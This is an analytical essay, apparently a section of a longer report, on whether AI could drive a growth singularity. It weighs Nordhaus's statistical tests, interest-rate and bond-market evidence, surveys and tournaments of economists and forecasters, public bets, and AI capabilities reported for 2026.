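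Fast automation is doubtful even if the technology is ready. As Korinek told NPR, "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. Firms have to reorganize their work and change contracts, and customers have to trust the result. Most firms also used computers for far less than the machines could do, often for many years.

The argument is weaker if double-digit growth does not need all five assumptions. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 with almost no help from research, so the fifth assumption seems unnecessary for a short burst of growth, though it matters much more for keeping growth high afterwards. The assumptions are also not independent. If they were, and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33 percent. But AI that could take over work across the whole economy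 could probably take over a lot of research too, so the combined probability should be higher.

Most of these reasons would weaken by 2080 or 2100, dates that Moll and Imas do not discuss. Firms that take 30 years to adopt a technology could still finish adopting it well before the end of the century.

### Delay or prevention?

Two earlier reviews cover most of these objections. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy considers, among others, the difficulty of automating everything, diminishing returns to research and how far growth of 30 percent is from anything on record. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. They found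 that none decisively ruled out explosive growth.

That conclusion is open to a lot of doubt. FAI describes both reviews as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Besiroglu's opponent in the Asterisk debate objects more specifically that every growth model simplifies the world, and that the further economists take a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that a once harmless simplification will cause errors. A model that fits an economy growing by 2 percent may be wrong about one growing by 30 percent.

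For a forecast to 2100, it matters whether an obstacle would only delay explosive growth or prevent it. Slow adoption, missing data, cautious investors and the time it takes to build factories all look like delays. Unreliable AI systems are probably a delay too, as long as engineers eventually learn to make them reliable. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if the rules covered nearly all large economies and lasted for generations. If a few countries without such rules grew by 30 percent a year, they would soon make up most of the world economy.

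Potlogea and Ho tested some delays in GATE, a model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI. They added several obstacles at once, including the pessimistic assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks. The obstacles slowed growth at each stage, but world output still grew by 12 percent a year once machines did 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation. This result is relevant only if full automation is possible, which the model cannot establish.

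If *β* is greater than *λ*, the increasing difficulty of research could prevent an explosion in AI efficiency, but this objection is weaker once machines can build more machines.

The things most likely to prevent a singularity are those that machines cannot supply. Some people may always want a human priest, teacher or athlete, and land and certain minerals may stay scarce. If these are essential, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is below 1, output cannot become infinite. But ten years of 30 percent growth would be enough for a singularity, and would make the economy only about 14 times as large. The formula for weak links shows roughly how much machines would have to take over to make that possible.

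With an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to do 93 percent of the economy's work, measured by cost, if the people and equipment they displaced stayed idle. If all the displaced people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, 73 percent would be enough. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the figures are 99.8 percent and 84 percent. These calculations favor AI because they assume that everything machines do is free and unlimited. Even so, a singularity would be possible with people keeping a substantial share of the work forever, provided that displaced workers could move to that work.

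The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If machines took 75 years to make the economy 14 times as large, they would add only about 3.6 percentage points a year to growth. Added to the present 3 percent, that would be the fastest sustained growth the world has ever had, but still less than half the lower threshold for explosive growth. An obstacle that only slows automation can therefore prevent a singularity, as can one that stops it.

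## Do current data and market prices show one coming?

If machines are taking over work fast enough to cause a singularity, economic statistics should eventually show it. Bond prices might show it sooner, because they depend on what investors expect. In the best-known check of the statistics, a paper first released in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity is "not near". Spending on AI has risen sharply since then, but productivity growth has not, and the evidence from interest rates is hard to interpret.

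### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, a fixed number of workers and a growing stock of computers and software produce everything. The machines get 10 percent better each year and can replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Machines therefore take over more and more of production, including the production of more machines, and after about 70 years growth goes off the chart. (Wages soar too. By year 80 they grow by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income has shrunk almost to nothing.)

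Nordhaus ran six tests on American data up to about 2015. The list below comes from a 2017 revision of the paper.

1. Machines should be able to replace workers easily. Estimates of the elasticity are close to 1, the dividing line between an economy that takes off and one that doesn't, so this test is ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth should speed up. It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. From 2000 to 2014, total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital do not explain, grew by only 1.0 percent a year.
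3. Capital's share of income should head toward 100 percent. It has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000.
4. The capital stock should grow faster than output, and by a widening margin. It has grown slightly more slowly than output since 1960.
5. Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. They do, mainly because of software and other intellectual property. The share of computers themselves was falling in the latest data.
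6. Official figures might be missing the growth. If they understated improvements in computers, the industries that use computers would show a surge in productivity, and there was no broad surge.

Only the tests of capital's share of income and of computers and software came out positive, and Nordhaus calls both weakly positive. In the model, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level in the United States around 2100, give or take 20 years. Computers and software would take more than a century to become that dominant.

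Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending toward the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, goods with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of total spending. Information services were an exception, with falling prices and a rising share. Overall, the shift in spending slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

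Hanson, who thinks a jump in growth is plausible, notes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that the data reject four of the six predictions and that the other two imply a wait of a century or more. Hanson says other economic models of a singularity are possible, but considers this one a good standard and suggests that anyone who disagrees look for a simple model that fits the data better. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change.

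Nordhaus got his estimates of a century or more by extending past trends at their past pace, which amounts to assuming that AI will not speed them up. Those estimates deserve less weight than the negative results, such as the lack of any rise in productivity growth, though that finding covers only the years up to 2014.

### The same tests in 2026

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates twelve indicators every month, including three of Nordhaus's tests. The lab compares each indicator's average over the past year with the range expected from its history up to 2019. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of an economic transformation, and one in the top twentieth as strong evidence.

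| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how much of the price of goods goes to owners of capital |
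| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six of the twelve indicators landed in the top fifth, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed and the indicators were unrelated. But several of the six measure nearly the same thing, so they are weaker evidence than six unrelated indicators would be. The lab also compares today's readings with 2010 levels, so a long-running trend gets a high rating just by continuing. Both of the strong ratings come from such trends.

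Capital's share of income is also a doubtful sign because Nordhaus counted all income that does not go to workers as capital's, including profits. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, separated the cost of using capital from pure profits, the money left after a firm has paid for labor and capital. Barkai found that labor's share had fallen because pure profits had risen, not because firms were spending more of their income on capital. Weaker competition could produce the same pattern without any automation.

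The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because an approaching singularity could raise or lower that ratio. Capital might at first grow faster than output as machines multiplied, but in a fully automated economy each machine would produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. The test's negative result is therefore weak evidence on whether a singularity is coming.

One of Nordhaus's signs, computing's share of business equipment, was falling in his data but has since recovered to its level of the early 2000s. Investment in AI has grown much faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had capital spending of $155 billion in 2022. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026, which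 would be nearly five times the 2022 figure.

Wachter and Wachter argue that firms spending this much would risk bankruptcy if their profits didn't grow in proportion, so the spending indicates how large a boom they expect. In the moderate version of their model, which Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes, the AI sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of the economy and adds about 5 percent to output by 2030. That is a little over one percentage point of extra growth a year for four years. Growth is much faster in some of the model's other scenarios, but those require further productivity booms in 2029 and 2030. If firms are building too much because each wants to beat the others, their spending overstates the coming boom.

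Productivity is the most important sign, but the evidence on it is disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February 2026 that a productivity revival had begun, according to Fortune (2026). The lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth in July. Both could be right if the gains are real but limited to a few firms. Fortune reports that many businesses still use AI minimally, while Brynjolfsson has found a small group that automate whole processes and finish weeks of work in hours. If firms that produce 2 percent of national output doubled their productivity, national output would rise just once, by about 2 percent.

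### What interest rates should show

Investors may expect changes that do not yet appear in statistics. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes watching long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save for then and may prefer to borrow, while people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save at all. Either belief should push real rates up.

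In the simplest textbook model, the size of the effect is

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose *γ* is 1, impatience is 1 percent and nobody fears extinction. Expected growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent. Chow and colleagues use Davidson's line of 30 percent growth a year, and anyone certain of that would demand a real rate of 31 percent.

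Hardly anyone is certain, and a moderate probability affects interest rates much less than certainty would. An extra dollar would be worth far less to its owner after a singularity, and nothing after extinction. If there is a chance *p* of either before a bond matures in *T* years, lenders will want at most about (1 / (1 − *p*))^(1/*T*) − 1 in extra interest a year.

| Chance of a singularity or extinction before the bond matures | Extra interest on a 10-year bond | Extra interest on a 30-year bond |
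|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

These are rough upper limits, since an extra dollar would keep some value even in a very rich world. A 10 percent chance of a singularity within 30 years adds about a third of a percentage point to interest rates, which their ordinary movements could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of a singularity soon, but weak evidence that they think it impossible.

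In their original essay of January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described ten-year real rates as elevated, but not decisively outside their historical range.

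The test works only if growth expectations move interest rates. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-protected government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide few independent cases. The researchers also found a similar link in surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries.

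Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices even if investors expected AI to be extremely powerful.

### Why rates could stay low anyway

A minority of investors who expect a singularity may be unable to move the market. They could bet on rising interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but they might lose money for decades before they were proved right, and they would never collect if humanity went extinct. Government borrowing, central banks and changes in saving also affect real rates, so even a large rise would not necessarily come from AI.

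People who expect AI either to create great wealth or to take away most jobs might save more to protect themselves against an uncertain income. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The interest-rate test would miss that acceleration.

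Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different doubt, that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want more money after a singularity and save for it now.

### How bonds react to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested the theory in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which extends a study they first released in 2025. They tracked the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates that the bonds pay, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should rise if a better model makes investors expect faster growth. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

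The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields changed little around the other 13, after which forecasters expected it later. The pattern does not depend on any single release, and it mostly holds after accounting for central bank meetings and other economic news. But dropping certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant, so it rests on rather few events.

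Under the simple theory, the fall means that an average release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or made them think an extreme outcome less likely. Over 30 releases, the cuts to expected growth would add up to about 1.5 percentage points. A cut that large is hard to believe during three years of rapid AI progress, so the simple theory probably leaves something out.

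Good news about AI may mainly enrich people who already own shares, and they may put some of the gains into safe bonds, which lowers yields. According to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the fall in yields need not mean that investors expect slower growth. Faster growth could also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. In that case, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price. They also found little unusual movement in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI companies.

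In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found the opposite reaction to releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around those releases. With them included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The bond market seems to react to AI news, but economists cannot yet tell from the reaction whether investors expect faster growth.

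### How much warning would there be?

Even perfect data might give little warning. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model the loop in which AI software improves itself, with a *B* of 0.39 in the hyperbolic equation. Software quality in their model initially doubles about every four and a half months.

They then imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens. The observer knows the starting pace of progress and exactly how fast it would accelerate. The observer only has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. The answer depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few big ones.

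| Each improvement multiplies software quality by | Improvements the observer must see | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

Small steps give the observer far more data. If each step speeds up research by half as much, the observer needs only about 1.6 times as many steps, because the acceleration builds up with each step. With big steps, most of the explosion has happened before the observer has enough cases to judge.

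People might not have time to respond even if they knew an explosion was under way. Suppose each improvement doubles software quality and a response takes a year. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, the response must start while doublings still take about 5.6 months. Doublings are already faster than that when the model starts, so even a response begun then would be too late.

Li and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. In practice, detection would take longer, because nobody knows the pace in advance and outsiders see papers and product releases instead of a clean list of improvements. On the other hand, the model covers only AI software, and the wider economy would need time to build factories and change how it works.

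National statistics have the opposite weakness, because ordinary booms and recessions hide small changes in growth. Suppose these move growth up or down by 1.5 percentage points in a typical year, and each year is independent of the last. To detect a lasting rise of *d* percentage points with the same 5 percent chance of error, an economist needs about (4.9/*d*)² years of data. Confirming a rise of one point takes about 24 years, while a rise of five points takes about one year. The rise in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, which is less than half a point, would take about a century. Growth of 15 percent would be obvious at once, but only after the singularity had begun.

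The lack of warning signs in today's data is therefore mostly evidence about the next few years. If the chance of a singularity were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of one would be 4.9 percent within ten years and 31 percent by 2100. If the data also ruled one out before 2031, which is a generous assumption, those chances would fall to 2.5 and 29 percent.

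## What odds have economists and forecasters given?

Few people have published a probability of explosive growth by 2100, and those who have did not all answer the same question. Some estimated the chance of 15 percent annual growth and others the chance of 30 percent, and some considered only the United States. Roodman's median date of 2047 comes from a model he does not treat as a forecast. The best comparison comes from a forecasting contest in which two groups answered the same question and read each other's arguments. One group's final probability was ten times the other's.

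### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants included 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent.

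The Institute wanted the two groups to learn from each other, so it rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent.

One possible reason was that people with dozens of questions to answer had not spent long enough on this one. For a follow-up study, the Institute therefore recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, they each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarize them to their opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

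The tournament's question is slightly easier to satisfy than the definition of a singularity, because it requires only one year of fast growth. The answers can still be compared with the base rates for another jump in growth by 2100, which were 0.6 percent counting in years and 16 percent counting in doublings of output. The superforecasters' final forecast fell between those two figures, and the AI experts' was above both.

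### Davidson's 10 percent

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would push world growth past a higher threshold, 30 percent a year, this century. Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow until the world economy doubled only every 50 years or so, about 1.4 percent a year.

The 10 percent is roughly the product of two probabilities. Davidson thought it more than 30 percent likely that someone would develop human-level AI early enough for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100 and, if that happened, more than a third likely that growth would explode. All three figures are lower bounds, so 10 percent is not Davidson's best guess.

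Estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100 varied widely. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, put it at 80 percent, while Davidson had arrived at about 20 percent using a different method. Multiplying each by a third gives about a 27 percent or 7 percent chance of explosive growth.

### A forecast that ignores how AI is going

The 20 percent comes from an earlier report by Davidson on "semi-informative priors". Davidson estimated the odds of human-level AI that someone should give if they knew that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded, but knew nothing about how close they were. The central estimates were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

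In its simplest form, the method treats each year of research as a trial that either succeeds or fails. Davidson starts by choosing a first-trial probability, the chance that the field would have succeeded in its very first year, based on how often other ambitious research projects and major technologies have succeeded. Each failed year then lowers the estimate a little, because a long run of failures suggests that the problem is hard. If the first-trial probability is 1 in *N*, then after *n* failures

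chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

chance of success within the next *m* trials = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 percent, and in the 80 years to 2100 it was 80/443, or 18 percent.

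The 64 years of failure matter less here than the starting odds. Someone who started with odds of 1 in 300 would have expected many years of failure, so 64 is not very surprising. Starting at 1 in 100 instead gives a 33 percent chance by 2100, and starting at 1 in 1,000 gives 7 percent.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials, since the field had far more people and computing power in 2020 than in 1960. So Davidson tried versions in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in total AI research to date, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Each doubling then counts as about 70 trials. These versions generally give higher odds for the near future because research and computing power have been growing fast. They are the reason Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 is 8 percent rather than 4 percent.

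### What has changed since 2021?

AI systems have still not replaced people in most jobs, so the years since 2020 count as failures. In the example above, six more failed years lower the chance of human-level AI by 2100 only from 18 to 17 percent. If we count trials by computing power instead of by year, and computing power doubles every six months, five years contain about 700 failed trials. Those failures are a much stronger reason to lower the estimated chance of success per trial, though each year also brings many more trials.

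However, the method ignores any progress short of success, and AI has progressed very quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' expected dates have moved closer. In the latest large survey it cites, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to adopt the technology, moved from 2164 to 2116.

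Davidson's 30 percent chance of human-level AI arriving in time to affect this century's growth therefore looks too low. Doubling it to 60 percent, as an illustration, would raise the chance of explosive growth from 10 to 20 percent if his other factor stayed at a third.

It is less clear how the other factor, the chance that growth explodes once human-level AI exists, has changed. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put this chance at about 50 percent by 2100, which would raise the 20 percent figure to 30 percent. Most economists would put the chance of such an explosion far lower.

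### What did economists expect in 2026?

Economists gave explosive growth very low odds before the recent advances in AI. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy discusses a survey in which experts forecast, on average, that world output per person would grow 2.1 percent a year to 2100. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent. But the survey had no question about explosive growth, didn't mention AI as a possible cause of it, and showed the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century. Average growth below 5 percent also doesn't rule out a late singularity, because 75 years of 2 percent growth followed by 15 years of 15 percent growth average about 4 percent.

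Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete on average. Respondents forecast US growth, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by that year. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

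| Forecasts of average US growth, 2045–2049 | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

All the figures are medians, and the range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The typical economist gave growth only a 10 percent chance of exceeding 7 percent in the late 2040s, even if AI had surpassed people at most tasks 15 years earlier. The chance of 15 percent growth must be lower still. For the years before 2050, these economists would put it at a few percent at most, instead of Davidson's "more than a third."

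The economists' main reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

The survey is much less informative about 2100, since slow adoption could delay faster growth until after 2049 without preventing it. Its scenarios also describe AI in 2030, so a world in which AI surpasses people in 2035 would count as slow or moderate progress.

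Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, so the sample may not be representative, although the results for economists changed little when the researchers corrected for differences in experience and location. Respondents also saw a chart of past growth while forecasting, which Karger and colleagues concede may have pulled their answers toward past growth rates.

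Some individual forecasts were also much more extreme than the medians. One participating superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted that the American economy would grow 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, it would become more than 250 times as large.

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel of experts about growth in 2050. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5 percent for advanced economies if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. The median forecast for developing countries was only about 6 percent, because some experts thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. At those rates, the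 world economy would grow about twice as fast as it does today, which is still far from a singularity.

### Are the published forecasts really forecasts?

The economist Tom Cunningham collected estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, most of them for about the next ten years. His extended list, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), covers 14 studies published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve of the estimates are below 3 percentage points a year, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

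The two high figures depend on particular assumptions and are not straightforward predictions. The 18 comes from a scenario in which machines take over all work within 20 years. The 30 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model with its standard settings, but Erdil, the model's lead author, does not expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years.

The low estimates are less independent than they look, because several share a method or a key figure. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Firms would save 27 percent of the labor cost on each of these tasks, or about 1.2 percent of all labor costs. Because labor is only part of total costs, productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank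 used the same framework for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, also used the 23 percent figure. If 23 percent is far too low, the estimates that rely on it are too low as well.

### Putting money on it

In August 2026, Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others on whether growth would explode by the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American output per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because output is compared with the earlier peak. A decision by statisticians to include AI systems in the population would not count either.

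The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. That is not a shared forecast. It only suggests that one side thinks the chance is above 20 percent and the other thinks it is below. The fast-growth side may need to be more confident than that, since money would be worth less to the winners in a much richer world. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.)

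Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill, and Hanson supported Moll. Hanson's position is consistent with expecting another jump in growth after 2033.

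Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager, in which the researcher Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would rise by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. The odds were again four to one, but Barnett had more than twice as long to win.

Converting these numbers into a constant yearly chance shows how far apart they are.

| Source of the number | Event | Chance | Constant chance per year |
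|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | World growth above 15% in a year before 2100 | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | World growth above 15% in a year before 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Davidson, 2021 | World growth of 30% a year by 2100 | at least 10% | at least 0.1% |
| Barnett's break-even point | World output or energy use up 30% in a year before 2043 | 20% | 1.1% |
| MacAskill's break-even point | US output per person up 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 20% | 3.0% |

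If the yearly chance were constant, the AI experts' 25 percent for the century would imply less than a 3 percent chance by the end of 2033. A typical AI expert from the 2022 tournament should then have taken Moll's side of the bet. A 20 percent chance by 2033 is a much bolder claim than a 25 percent chance by 2100, even though the comparison is rough. The American economy could grow by 15 percent in a year when the world economy did not, and AI experts may think the chance is highest in the next decade or two.

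### Why don't the two sides agree?

The Asterisk essay's author argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in 2023 and says people are still having the same debate because all the arguments are weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, is compatible with both explosive and ordinary growth, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People are left with their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

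We can test this with the tournament. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and 25 percent means 1 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, people update their odds by multiplying them by a number that measures how strong the evidence is. If both groups judge the evidence the same way, they multiply their odds by the same number, but their probabilities come close together only if that number is very large or very small.

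| Evidence multiplies the odds by | Someone who began at 5% | Someone who began at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.7% |

Evidence that doubles or even triples the odds is useful, but the two people would still disagree widely after seeing it. The essay is therefore right that disagreement can last without either side being stubborn or careless.

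Weak evidence does not explain why the gap widened, though. The superforecasters went from 5 to 2.5 percent, which roughly halved their odds. The same response to the same arguments would have taken the AI experts from 25 to about 14 percent, but their median did not move. Either the groups judged the arguments differently, or the superforecasters changed their forecasts for another reason, such as seeing that other superforecasters had lower numbers.

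In Karger and colleagues' survey, disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16 percent of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about AI progress itself for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The results contradict Cunningham's view that people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. The breakdown may understate the role of AI, since two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may still imagine very different machines. But the results fit the essay's explanation fairly well, because economists who were asked to assume very capable AI still relied on what they knew about earlier technologies.

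Other writers trace the dispute to more specific beliefs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists take bottlenecks much more seriously than AI researchers do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the dispute to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. These explanations are compatible with the essay's, since people rely on their starting beliefs about bottlenecks partly because nobody has measured bottlenecks well. They also give more reason for hope, because better measurements could bring the two sides closer even if more debate cannot.

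Karger and colleagues found that views differed more within each group in their survey than between the groups, so dividing forecasters into two opposing camps is too simple. The typical AI expert expected American growth of only 3 percent in the late 2040s. This is consistent with the tournament, because someone can expect 3 percent growth in 2049 and still see a 25 percent chance of one explosive year before 2100. But it means the boldest published forecasts are a poor guide to what most people who work on AI believe.

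The bet will provide some new evidence by early 2034, though perhaps not enough to settle the disagreement about 2100. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 20 percent chance by the end of 2033 and a 50 percent chance by 2100. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2033, they should lower their estimate for 2100 to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. A superforecaster who started at 2.5 percent for 2100 would barely change their estimate, so the two would still be more than 30 percentage points apart.

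## How should the chance of an early arrival be weighed?

If we count how often growth has jumped per doubling of output, the chance of another jump in the ten years to 2036 is only 2 or 3 percent. So the people who bet on explosive growth by the end of 2033 can't have got their confidence from economic history. The case for an early arrival, meaning a singularity that begins by 2036, is an inside view based on what AI systems have recently started to do.

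### What AI did in 2026

Mathematics is the most striking example. Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a famous Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids.

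*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists AI results from other fields. AI proved a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Patel thinks this kind of ability matters more for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company only needs to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can test. Much of the progress in AI also comes from combining existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and one AI researcher told Patel how people could have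 invented it two years earlier.

Ord objects that AI is automating proofs but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

There is also direct evidence from inside the AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's contribution. "Led" means roughly that the AI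 did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised, and Claude did none of the work entirely alone.

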